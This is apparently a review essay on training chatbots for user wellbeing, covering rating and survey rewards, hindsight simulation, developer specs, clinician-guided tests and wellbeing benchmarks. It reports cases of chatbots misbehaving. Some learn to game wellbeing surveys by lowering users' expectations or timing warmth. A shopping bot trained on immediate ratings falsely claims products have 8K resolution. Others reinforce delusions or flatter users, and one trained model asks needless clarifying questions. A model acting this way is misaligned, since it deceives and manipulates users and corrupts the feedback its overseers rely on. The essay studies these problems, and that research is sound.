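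Rewarding results over a longer period can make this problem better or worse. A system that plans further ahead can find slower ways to change people and has more time to benefit from the changes. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple version of the model, a system with a long enough horizon will always change the user if the changed user gives a higher average reward in the long run. But a longer horizon also takes in delayed harms, such as the loss of trust caused by clickbait. So replacing ratings with a survey a year later would discourage some kinds of harmful influence and encourage others.

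The examples are deliberately small, and they show that each option can fail but not how often it would. The model also assumes that the developer knows how users' preferences would develop without the AI. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously hopeful, because people help friends and students in acceptable ways without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

### Gaming a wellbeing survey

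A wellbeing survey used as a reward would favour anything that raised the answers, and improving users' lives is only one way to do that. Suppose people judge their lives against their expectations, so that a user's answer is

5 + (how life is going − what the user expected)

If a user's life is at 6 and their expectations are at 8, they answer 3 on the survey. The chatbot could raise the answer to 5 by helping the user improve their life from 6 to 8, or by persuading them to expect only 6, which is probably easier to do in conversation. Lowering expectations can be legitimate. A counsellor may help someone by questioning an impossible standard, and the user may truly feel better. But the same training could teach a chatbot to talk a user out of leaving a bad job or a bad marriage, and the survey would record an equal gain.

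A chatbot could also raise users' survey answers without changing how they feel. It might mention that most people rate their lives a 7, or describe ordinary weeks as wonderful. It might be especially warm just before the survey arrives, or leave users feeling that a low answer would be ungrateful. The average would also rise if unhappy users became less likely to respond. Even without any planning by the model, training would make responses more common if they happened to come before higher scores.

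These are predictions, but something similar has happened in simulations by Williams and colleagues, where a model trained on user feedback learned to identify the users who would reward harmful advice. A monthly survey would be harder to game than a thumbs-up because the link between a response and the score is much weaker. That weak link also makes the survey hard to learn from, so any method that solved the credit assignment problem would make gaming easier too.

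A developer could detect some kinds of gaming by adding the calibration questions from Benjamin and colleagues to the survey. If users of a new chatbot rated their lives higher and also rated the same circles darker, part of the apparent gain would probably be a change in how they used the scale. The check would be incomplete, because only about three-fifths of the differences in scale use were common to all kinds of question. It would miss a chatbot that changed only what people meant by a satisfying life.

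A developer could also keep the survey out of the reward and use it to check the finished model. Anderson and colleagues propose starting this way, with voluntary follow-ups days or weeks later that use established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction With Life Scale, and training on the answers only where researchers have validated them. They accept that follow-ups are noisy and raise privacy concerns, but argue that the usual alternative is to optimise for engagement, which can also affect users in the long run without anyone checking. Keeping the survey out of the reward would protect it only partly, because a developer who used survey scores to choose which version to release would still favour whatever raised the answers.

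## Does feedback given after the outcome train better models?

A rating of one piece of advice is easier to learn from than a yearly wellbeing survey because it concerns a single conversation. If the user gives the rating after acting on the advice, it can also reflect what happened. Real outcomes take time to appear, so most of the methods researchers have built simulate them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the most direct version, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a rater sees a simulated outcome before judging the conversation.

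### Foresight and hindsight

Whether advice is good for a user depends on what happens once they act on it. Liang and colleagues therefore define the user's utility over the period after the conversation:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ...

Here r₀, r₁ and so on measure how well things go at each step by the user's own preferences, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count less. Nobody can observe U when the conversation ends, so anyone who rates the conversation then has to rely on what they expect U to be.

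The foresight value is the utility that the user or annotator expects after reading the chatbot's replies. The hindsight value is the utility expected under a world model, which predicts what will happen. The developer withholds the chatbot's replies from this model. Ordinary ratings reward the foresight value. A chatbot can raise it by giving advice that works out well, but also by making the user too hopeful, which does not raise the hindsight value.

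The world model can still be wrong. If it underestimates how often bakeries close, training will reward a chatbot for encouraging people to open them. Liang and colleagues argue that such errors do less damage because they don't depend on what the chatbot wrote, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the user. But training could steer users towards whichever choices the world model overrates, much as it exploits the errors of a reward model.

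### A television without 8K resolution

Liang and colleagues trained shopping chatbots in five steps:

1. A simulated customer with a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asks the chatbot about three televisions. The chatbot has a table of their features, which the customer can't see.
2. The customer buys one of the three or leaves without buying.
3. The customer learns whether the purchase meets the requirement.
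4. The customer compares this conversation with one from another shop and picks the better service.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on those choices, using either a reward model or DPO.

Only the third step is new. Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model from 2024, served as the customer, the judge and the world model, and supplied 11,000 comparisons for each task.

The researchers scored each decision by its "true utility". Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

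In one test, none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did. Suppose the false claim leaves the customer 90% sure of having found the cheapest suitable television, and buying it is worth 1 if the customer is right and −1 if not. The foresight value of the purchase, meaning its expected value before the customer learns the truth, is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The honest answer has a value of 0 because the customer buys nothing, so the false claim would get the higher immediate rating. Once the customer learns the truth, the purchase is worth −1, and the honest answer would be rated higher.

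Training enlarged this difference. After reinforcement learning on immediate ratings, a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 from simulated customers, on a scale from −1 to 1, but their true utility averaged −0.71. Since no decision can score below −1, at least 71% of the customers must have bought something unsuitable. Hindsight training raised true utility to 0.18, and satisfaction was 0.41. When the small Llama-2 model served as its own world model, true utility was still 0.12, so even a rough simulator helped.

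Chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses showed the same pattern. Some of the benefit carried over to tests unrelated to shopping. On a set of tests for invented facts, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.50 after hindsight training and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. Sycophancy hardly changed. The share of answers that shifted with the user's stated preferences was 68.5% before training, 66.7% after hindsight training and 70% after training on immediate ratings.

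### Two hundred shoppers

The researchers then recruited 200 people and gave each a shopping scenario. Half consulted a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate ratings, and half a version trained with hindsight. Participants chose what to ask about, read replies that the model had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

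| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings of the two chatbots were not really different, or were slightly higher for the one that misled people. Their later ratings differed by more than a point. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, immediate ratings had no clear relationship to true utility.

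The study had many participants but only ten scenarios, and because the replies were prepared in advance, many people must have read the same ones. It is therefore reliable evidence of how people reacted to those replies, but weaker evidence of how the models behave, since it includes only ten examples from each. The researchers also tested the models on 1,200 scenarios, but with simulated customers.

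Liang and colleagues checked the simulated judge by having 30 people evaluate each of ten other scenarios. The majority agreed with Llama-3.1-70B about which shop was better in all ten, and the model's purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%. A majority vote also doesn't show how much the 30 people disagreed with one another.

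The trained models date from 2023 and 2024 and were small for their time. A stronger model might lie less often before this training, so training on immediate ratings would have less dishonesty to amplify. It might also find subtler ways to make a product sound suitable.

The models tested differ from current ones, and the outcome measured is even further from wellbeing. Participants received a requirement, learned within minutes whether a product met it, and never had to use the television. A developer could also have caught the false claim without hindsight by comparing the reply with the table of features. Hindsight would add most when no such table exists, as with advice about a job or a relationship, but those outcomes are much harder to simulate.

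Even in the shop, hindsight missed some misleading advice. One simulated customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it and found that the racks were adjustable. The true utility was 770/950, or 0.81, but the customer had no way of knowing about the missed saving. Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle" hindsight, in which the rater receives full information about the options, but people in real life rarely learn how the option they turned down would have worked out.

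### From a purchase to a marriage

Suppose a user asks whether to leave their spouse. To show a rater the outcome of each possible response, a simulator would need to know or predict:

- what the marriage is like, including the spouse's side of it
- what the user will do after reading the response
- how the spouse, any children and their friends will react
- how the user will feel years later, and what they will value by then

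A table supplied most of this information for the television, but nearly all of it comes from the conversation for the marriage, which makes it hard to keep the world model separate. Without the conversation, the simulator has almost no information about the couple. With it, a chatbot that describes the spouse as controlling may influence both the user and the prediction. Giving the simulator only the user's messages would help at first, but after an hour the user may be repeating the chatbot's description.

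The simulation would also have to cover a long period. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after step N can distort the difference in utility between two chatbots by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest r − lowest r) / (1 − γ)

The first factor, γᴺ⁺¹, is the share of the largest possible difference that the simulation might miss. If each step is a month and γ is 0.99, a one-year simulation could miss 88% of the possible difference, and a five-year simulation 54%. With a television, the customer learns the relevant fact almost at once. The proof also treats the user's preferences as fixed, although a divorce could easily change them.

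Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not be enough for situations that unfold in several stages. They suggest simulations that adapt to the context and personal models that account for differences in preferences and risk tolerance, but they have built neither.

Improving the simulator is also difficult. If a developer asks people which of two predicted outcomes seems more realistic, their answers don't record how often each outcome occurs. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026), researchers took a language model that accurately predicted the results of a robot's pushes and trained it further on comparisons from a truthful judge. This training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability to outcomes that never happen.

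A fixed simulator can also become unreliable as the chatbot changes. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes training one model to propose AI experiments and rewarding it based on another model's predictions of their results. A fixed predictor gave good feedback early on, but became less reliable as the proposals changed. Researchers can update such a predictor by running more experiments, but updating a simulator of marriages would mean waiting to see how people's marriages turned out.

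### Waiting for the real outcome

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected delayed ratings from real users with BITE, a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends and again when a related email arrives. For example, someone who had asked about holidays might rate the conversation again after receiving a booking confirmation. The second prompt shows the original conversation and asks whether it influenced the user's decision. The extension also asks permission to share a record of the websites the user visited in between, which otherwise stays on their computer.

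Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which were rated twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust fell in 32 conversations and rose in 8, with an average change of −0.38 on a five-point scale. Relevance ratings fell in 36 and rose in 18. Clarity ratings fell in all 29 conversations where they changed.

These results are only suggestive. The fall in trust was the only statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and it would not remain significant after correcting for testing five ratings. The p-value for clarity was 0.068, which is far too high for 29 independent changes in the same direction. The test would give that value if only four people had changed their ratings, all downwards, so a few participants probably account for most of the shift. About 69% of the recorded conversations were about homework, and few were about relationships.

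The interviews help explain why people changed their minds. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the employer had repealed it. Another said answering the surveys made them more aware of how often the chatbot was overly affirming. The second case suggests that asking people to reflect may itself lower their ratings, whatever the outcome.

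Preference-based training uses only the differences between responses, so an equal fall in all ratings would not affect it. Delayed ratings matter for training when they change which response is rated higher, as they did for the two shopping chatbots. BITE recorded ratings of single conversations, with no alternatives to compare, so its data can't show how often this happens. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also did not train a model on the ratings.

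### Simulating the rest of the conversation

A developer can look a shorter distance ahead by simulating the next few turns of a conversation. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model this way using Llama-3.1-8B. For each possible response, GPT-4o-mini plays the user and continues the conversation, usually for up to two more turns. The reward is the average, over several such continuations, of

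task success + judge's score − length penalty

Task success depends on the final document, program or answer. Another language model scores how engaging the conversation was, and a penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write.

Suppose suggesting names for the bakery earns an immediate score of 0.7, while asking about the user's savings earns 0.4 because it doesn't yet provide anything. If simulated conversations that begin with names end with business plans that score 0.5 on average, and those that begin with the question end with plans that score 0.8, the new reward favours the question. The simulation stops before the bakery opens, so the new reward still rates the plan at the end of the conversation.

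Wu and colleagues also asked 201 people to write documents with one of three chatbots. Compared with the original model, the trained one increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. It performed better than a model that the researchers had simply instructed to ask more questions, which some users found repetitive.

But the training also made the model ask some unnecessary questions. On a separate test, the original model answered 90% of clear questions directly, while the trained model answered 72%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar side effect. After training on tasks that required questions to a simulated user, the model began asking for needless clarification in other conversations. The developers reduced the problem by adding penalties for unnecessary content and for asking for clarification instead of answering.

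Results also depend on how realistic the simulated user is. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants that differed only in the simulated user they practised with, then tested them on 283 people. An assistant trained with a language model told to act like a user earned higher rewards in training, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred an assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages 58% of the time. In automated tests, using a larger version of that simulator improved results further, but using a larger role-playing model did not.

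This finding is discouraging for using hindsight simulation on personal advice. Developers have millions of real messages from which a simulator can learn how users reply, but no comparable data on what those users did next or how it turned out, so a simulated divorce would be closer to role-play. The study also tested only whether better simulators produce assistants that people prefer, and those assistants may not do users more good.

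### Progress, regret and follow-ups

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the feedback that arrives soonest, the user's next message. The model reassesses its reply after seeing that message. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph and complains, training lowers the probability of the words that look less likely given the complaint. This method needs no ratings or simulator, but the model learns only from problems that the user notices and mentions straight away.

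Progress towards a goal is easiest to define in teaching. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) describes a tutor trained with DPO to make a simulated student's next answer more likely to be correct. The researchers say that work with real students is still needed. *StudentSim* (2026) trains a simulated student and uses it to reward a chess tutor. Competitive players rated this tutor's guidance above that of a tutor rewarded by GPT-5.4 playing the student. The players judged how well the explanations taught, but the study did not test whether anyone's chess improved.

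*MICA* (2026) rewards an emotional-support chatbot for moving a simulated user closer to feeling supported. Each response gets credit for its immediate effect and for later progress in the conversation. It could therefore reward a difficult question that upsets the user briefly but helps them ten minutes later. The reward still depends on how the simulator models a supported person, and it covers only one conversation.

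*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) defines regret as how far an action falls short of the best one available, rather than as a user being sorry they took advice. It argues that raters already judge unfinished work by imagining how it will turn out. Liang and colleagues call these imagined outcomes foresight, so the method doesn't use feedback given after the actual outcome.

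Training on users' later regret is still a proposal. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot about a love interest's ambiguous messages. Each time, the chatbot says the other person is probably just busy. Any one of these replies may be reasonable, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation. Comparing conversations by users' later regret could discourage this pattern, but Anderson and colleagues have not built a system to do it. In April 2025, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction but did not explain how it would measure it.

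*Learning through Discernment* (2026) proposes learning from what users do later, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking. Politeness may affect ratings, but it is less likely to affect whether someone returns a television. A return would have exposed the false claim about 8K resolution without a simulator or a survey. But if a user leaves their spouse, the developer usually has no record of it, and the separation alone would not show whether the chatbot's advice was good.

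## What do developers train and test for besides ratings?

Developers can decide how a chatbot should respond to someone considering a separation even if they can't see how the separation turns out. OpenAI and Anthropic have published long descriptions of the behaviour they want, and both use such text in training. Companies and outside researchers have tested how well the models meet these aims, mostly in simulated conversations, but have published far less on whether users are better off as a result.

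### Stated aims

In its August 2025 post on what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI wrote that if a user asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, for example, ChatGPT should ask questions and help them weigh the pros and cons instead of giving an answer. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and said it was improving how it measures usefulness over the long term.

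OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants from its models in its Model Spec, which it has revised repeatedly since 2024. It wants them to help users rather than flatter them, and not to change position just because a user wants agreement. In October 2025 it made some of these goals more explicit, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). For example, models should support users' relationships with other people and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be connected to distress. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, adds that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. OpenAI also trains it not to engage in romantic role-play with users who appear to be under 18.

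Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. The company wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a friend who cares about them, because it does them good and not because they feel compelled to. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, so Claude can write code for someone who doesn't want to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while also caring whether they have other sources of support.

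Other teams have stated different aims. The Meta team that trained AI characters for Instagram and WhatsApp, for example, described its goal as engagement.

### How a principle becomes a reward

A written principle can influence training through people or through another model. OpenAI intended the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024) to guide the researchers and annotators who create data for RLHF, while it worked on ways for models to learn from the text directly.

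Anthropic had published a method that relies on a model in 2022, under the name constitutional AI. The part that produces the reward works roughly like this:

1. The developer writes a principle, such as "choose the response that better helps the user reach their own decision".
2. A grader model reads the user's message, two possible responses and the principle.
3. The developer records how likely the grader is to pick each response.
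4. A reward model learns from these probabilities, much as it would from raters' choices.

In Anthropic's original experiments, the grader's choices replaced human ratings of harmlessness, but people still judged helpfulness. When a reward combines both sources, the result depends heavily on how much weight each one gets.

Suppose raters prefer the response that praises the bakery plan 73% of the time, while the grader picks the response that asks about savings 80% of the time. The raters' choices put praise ahead by log(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0, and the grader's put the question ahead by log(0.80/0.20), or about 1.4. If the grader counts for 30% of the reward, praise leads by 0.28. If it counts for 50%, the question leads by 0.20. If the model asks the question 80% of the time before training, training with β at 0.1 lowers that to about 20% when the grader counts for 30%, and raises it to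 about 97% when the grader counts for 50%. So a company can publish an excellent principle and still train a model that usually doesn't follow it, because the grader applying the principle counts for too little of the reward.

Grading responses against written principles fixes some of the problems with ratings. The grader has no personal stake in hearing that a plan to open a bakery is a good idea, and a developer who finds a loophole can rewrite the principle without recruiting new annotators.

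A written aim can also justify changes that users don't notice. OpenAI has tested safety summaries, which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise a risk of self-harm or violence that only becomes clear over time. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between responses with and without the summaries. A developer looking only at those preferences would have had no reason to add the summaries.

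But the people who write the principle and the model that interprets it now have to decide what is good for users. A principle that describes a worthwhile quality can still reward unwarranted agreement, as the supportiveness rubric in Meta's sycophancy study did.

Graders can also favour features that nobody meant to reward. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, gives points for meeting rubric criteria, so a longer answer has more chances to earn points. OpenAI now subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 2,313 characters, so its score fell from 58.4 to 56.5.

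Like an annotator, the grader can check whether ChatGPT asked sensible questions about the boyfriend, but not whether the user was glad a year later to have left him.

### Testing for emotional reliance

In an October 2025 update, OpenAI reported that it had trained and tested its model using detailed guides to sensitive conversations. It worked with more than 170 clinicians to write the guides, which describe good and bad responses. The guide to emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from signs that someone has become exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

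In one published example, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model responds warmly, explains that it is there to add to what people give the user rather than replace them, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier.

OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than a billion people used ChatGPT each week by September 2026. If the rate had stayed the same, that would be at least 1.5 million people.

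The company measured the update in three ways.

| Type of conversation | Failures in automated tests | Change in failures in live use | Change in failures according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 3% | −80% | −42% |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 73% → 8% | −65% | −39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% → 9% | −65% | −52% |

*The first two columns of results compare the update with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The clinicians compared it with GPT-4o.*

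For emotional reliance, the automated tests show a 94% drop in failures, more than twice the drop that clinicians found. The automated tests used GPT-5 as the baseline, while the clinicians used GPT-4o. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-4o was worse at avoiding unhealthy reliance, so the clinicians should, if anything, have found the bigger drop. The clinicians may have read different conversations. They could also object to things the guides left out, while the automated grader checked the model against the same guides that OpenAI had used to train it.

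OpenAI's choice of test conversations probably exaggerates the improvement too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. Suppose an old and a new model each fail in 10% of all conversations, independently of each other. On a test made up only of the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 90%, though neither is better. This problem should affect the figures for live use less, so the update probably did improve the model's responses, but by less than the jump from 50% to 97% suggests.

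Clinicians also disagreed with one another about whether a response was desirable, reaching the same conclusion only 71% to 77% of the time. For roughly a quarter of these judgments, a model that satisfied one clinician would have failed with another.

### Longer conversations

OpenAI later began testing with simulated users who try to draw out bad responses over many turns, because some problems appear only in long exchanges. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for an August update to ChatGPT, reports that 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with the company's policies on emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for the previous version. The difference was not statistically significant.

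At a score of 96.1% per message, a conversation in which the model wrote 20 messages would have only a 45% chance of containing no violations, if violations were independent. They probably cluster in particular conversations, so the true share of conversations without any is likely to be higher. The users were also deliberately difficult, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

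On self-harm, compliance fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant decline. But OpenAI had seen no increase in undesirable responses in its online experiments, so it released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. These experiments were a better check than the live test of the GPT-4o update because they measured how the model behaved rather than how much people liked it. They may still have missed a real decline, since OpenAI had estimated in 2025 that only about 0.05% of messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

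In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six of its tests for users under 18, including emotional reliance. That month it also released MentalHealthBench, developed with more than 80 licensed experts. Most earlier tests focused on emergencies, but MentalHealthBench covers a wider range of mental health conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes it among the evaluations of GPT-6.1 Terra, a model from October.

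### Results for other companies

In December 2025, Anthropic published a particularly hard test of sycophancy. It measured how often newer Claude models changed course when continuing real conversations in which an older Claude model had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.5 did so about 10% of the time and the smaller Haiku 4.5 about 37%. Anthropic thought the results reflected a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. In Meta's later study, some Claude models almost always challenged a single mistaken message. A low rate of sycophancy on single messages therefore doesn't show that a model will change course after earlier replies have been sycophantic.

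xAI's Grok 4.1, from November 2025, is an example of ratings and test results moving in opposite directions. The company reported that users preferred it to the previous model in about 65% of blind comparisons. Its model card gave a sycophancy rate of roughly 0.2, up from 0.07 for Grok 4.

The research organisation Transluce published a much larger independent test in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 users in crisis and 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI and other developers. Automated judges looked for 14 behaviours that the researchers had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69% to 82%.

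Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. For instance, recent models still helped with creative writing when the details suggested it might be about the user's own suicide. Transluce also found that, apart from banners pointing to sources of help, the companies' consumer apps were not generally safer than the versions they sell to software developers.

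Newer models connected users with human support more often than older ones, but apparently still not often enough. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research from October in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer people to resources.

Transluce's results are closer than most to evidence about users, because half of its 14 behaviours have clinically validated effects on people in crisis. For those behaviours, a transcript gives a reasonable indication of whether a response would help. Emotional reliance is harder to judge from a transcript, because a chatbot that encourages someone to see their friends complies with OpenAI's guide whether or not the person sees them.

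### Benchmarks for wellbeing

Several public benchmarks cover everyday life as well as emergencies. HumaneBench, which the organisation Building Humane Technology released in 2025, presents models with about 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. The researchers run each scenario with no special instructions, with instructions to put wellbeing first, and with instructions to disregard it. Three language models score the responses. Comparing the scores shows how easily a company or user could get a model to stop protecting wellbeing.

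The technology company Gloo introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark in 2025. Its 1,229 questions cover seven areas, including relationships, finances and faith. Some questions have correct answers, and language models grade the answers to the rest. A model can therefore earn part of its score by knowing facts about health or money, which is useful to users who ask for them but doesn't show how the model would treat someone who is lonely or in debt.

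*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, is the broadest of these benchmarks, combining 809 measures of behaviour from 26 sources. It labels each behaviour as beneficial or harmful and uses a language model to look for it in simulated conversations. The team ran 48,540 conversations with ten models, an average of six for each model and measure.

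The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skills, where desirable behaviours include guiding a student towards their own solution. The figures there were 45.9% and 16.3%. The models' rankings changed with the weight given to each part, so a company could truthfully advertise a high ranking under one weighting and not mention a lower ranking under another.

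Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had experts check the automated judge, and the majority of experts agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. On the researchers' measure, this agreement is two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect. The check matters because model judges can miss safety problems that a mental health professional would notice. But the experts were also reading transcripts, so their agreement shows that the judge applies the definitions properly, not that the behaviours improve anyone's life. None of the three benchmarks bases its scores on what later happened to real users.

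### Checking scores against users' lives

A company could test whether a better score means a better outcome by randomly assigning users to two versions of a chatbot and later surveying both groups about their wellbeing. Surveying all users would be impractical for studying emotional reliance. If 0.15% of users are affected and an update improves those users' wellbeing by half a standard deviation, the average across all users rises by only 0.00075 standard deviations. The company would need about 28 million completed surveys in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

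It would be much more practical to survey only users whom a classifier had flagged before the experiment began. Attached users are so rare that even if the classifier were right about 99% of them and 99% of everyone else, only about 13% of the users it flagged would be attached. But the experiment would need only about 3,700 completed surveys per group, fewer than OpenAI collected for its 2025 survey of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode.

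The published trials don't test whether training a chatbot on wellbeing principles does more good than training it on ratings. The Flourish trial, for example, compared the app only with a waiting list. The evidence of harm is also limited. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August review in *npj Digital Medicine* that examined 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots and catalogued 22 types. The reviewers concluded that it is still unclear how often sycophancy occurs and how it affects users.

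### Legal pressure

Companies also have legal reasons to run these tests. Under California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, operators of companion chatbots must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also maintain and publish a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by violations can sue. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot, but legislators removed that part.

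OpenAI also faces lawsuits, including some that state attorneys general brought in 2026. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* describes an earlier wrongful-death suit involving an American teenager, in which the company denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help. Because that defence rests on the chatbot's responses, courts may have to examine how those responses relate to the death, a link that company tests leave out.

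SB 243 will produce some new data, but mostly about what chatbots do. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but they don't have to find out whether those users got help.

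## Should a model serve a user's wellbeing over the user's stated preference?

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to give some answers that users would rather not hear. Whether a model should do so depends on what makes a person's life go well, and on who may decide that for someone else. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about both questions.

### Three theories and a bad novel

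The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of what is ultimately good for a person into three groups. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* attributes this division to the philosopher Derek Parfit.

- Hedonists believe that wellbeing consists of pleasure and the absence of pain.
- Desire theorists believe that it consists of getting what you want. In the standard version, the thing you want has to happen, but you don't have to feel satisfied or even find out.
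- Objective list theorists believe that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship and achievement, and usually pleasure as well.

Suppose a man spends his evenings writing a novel and shows each chapter to a chatbot, which tells him the book is brilliant. The book is dull, but he believes the chatbot and is happier than he has been for years. He never shows the novel to anyone else, so he never learns that it is dull.

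Suppose a chatbot overpraises a user's draft of a book, and he enjoys the praise. A hedonist would say the chatbot has improved his life. On a desire theory, the answer depends on what he wants. If he wants to write a good book, the praise hasn't satisfied that desire and may have stopped him from revising. If he only wants to enjoy his evenings, the praise has helped. On an objective list theory, he has gained pleasure but lost an accurate view of his work and perhaps the chance to write something better. Whether he is better off overall depends on how much each of these counts, which objective list theorists disagree about.

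The theories agree much more if the false belief has consequences. If he quits his job to finish the novel, runs out of money and gets twenty rejections, he is probably worse off according to all three.

Wellbeing surveys can't show what he has lost if he never finds out. A mood diary and a life satisfaction question would both show him doing well, because both rely on his own view of his life. Someone would have to read the novel to notice the loss. Users' ratings have the same limitation. In the study of Claude conversations, users who seemed to have acted on a false belief still gave more thumbs-up ratings than average.

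### What people would want on reflection

A model can avoid choosing between the novelist's wishes and somebody else's idea of his good by giving him what he would want if he knew the facts and thought clearly. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) notes that an AI system aimed at such informed preferences could avoid many errors caused by missing information and poor reasoning. The novelist presumably wouldn't want the praise if he knew it was empty.

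Some people would still want an AI's praise if they were better informed. The headline of *I thought AI's constant praise was annoying* (Caddy, 2026) quotes a user who said of AI, "I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits". More information wouldn't change this preference, because the user already knows that the praise is unreliable.

A stricter approach considers whether people endorse their own preferences. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), people hold several layers of preference at once, and these can conflict. For example, a user might enjoy praise but wish they didn't need it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying a preference an AI system has induced is not the same as the flourishing that comes with a commitment someone has thought through and remains free to revise.

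Nobody can observe what a user would want on reflection, so a developer would have to infer it from what the user says and does. Economists face a similar problem when people's choices depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. Many treat these inconsistencies as mistakes and try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this approach implicitly pictures a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They object that economists correct for the shell's errors to recover the agent's preferences without any psychological account of how the agent could have consistent preferences.

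Suppose the user who is thinking about opening a bakery wants to open it after an evening with an old friend who regrets playing it safe, but wants to keep their job after an evening reading pension statements. They know the same facts on both evenings and make no mistakes in reasoning, so correcting for errors leaves both preferences in place. There may be no fact about which one is really theirs. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their model of social media by assuming that the reflective self's preferences were the real ones.

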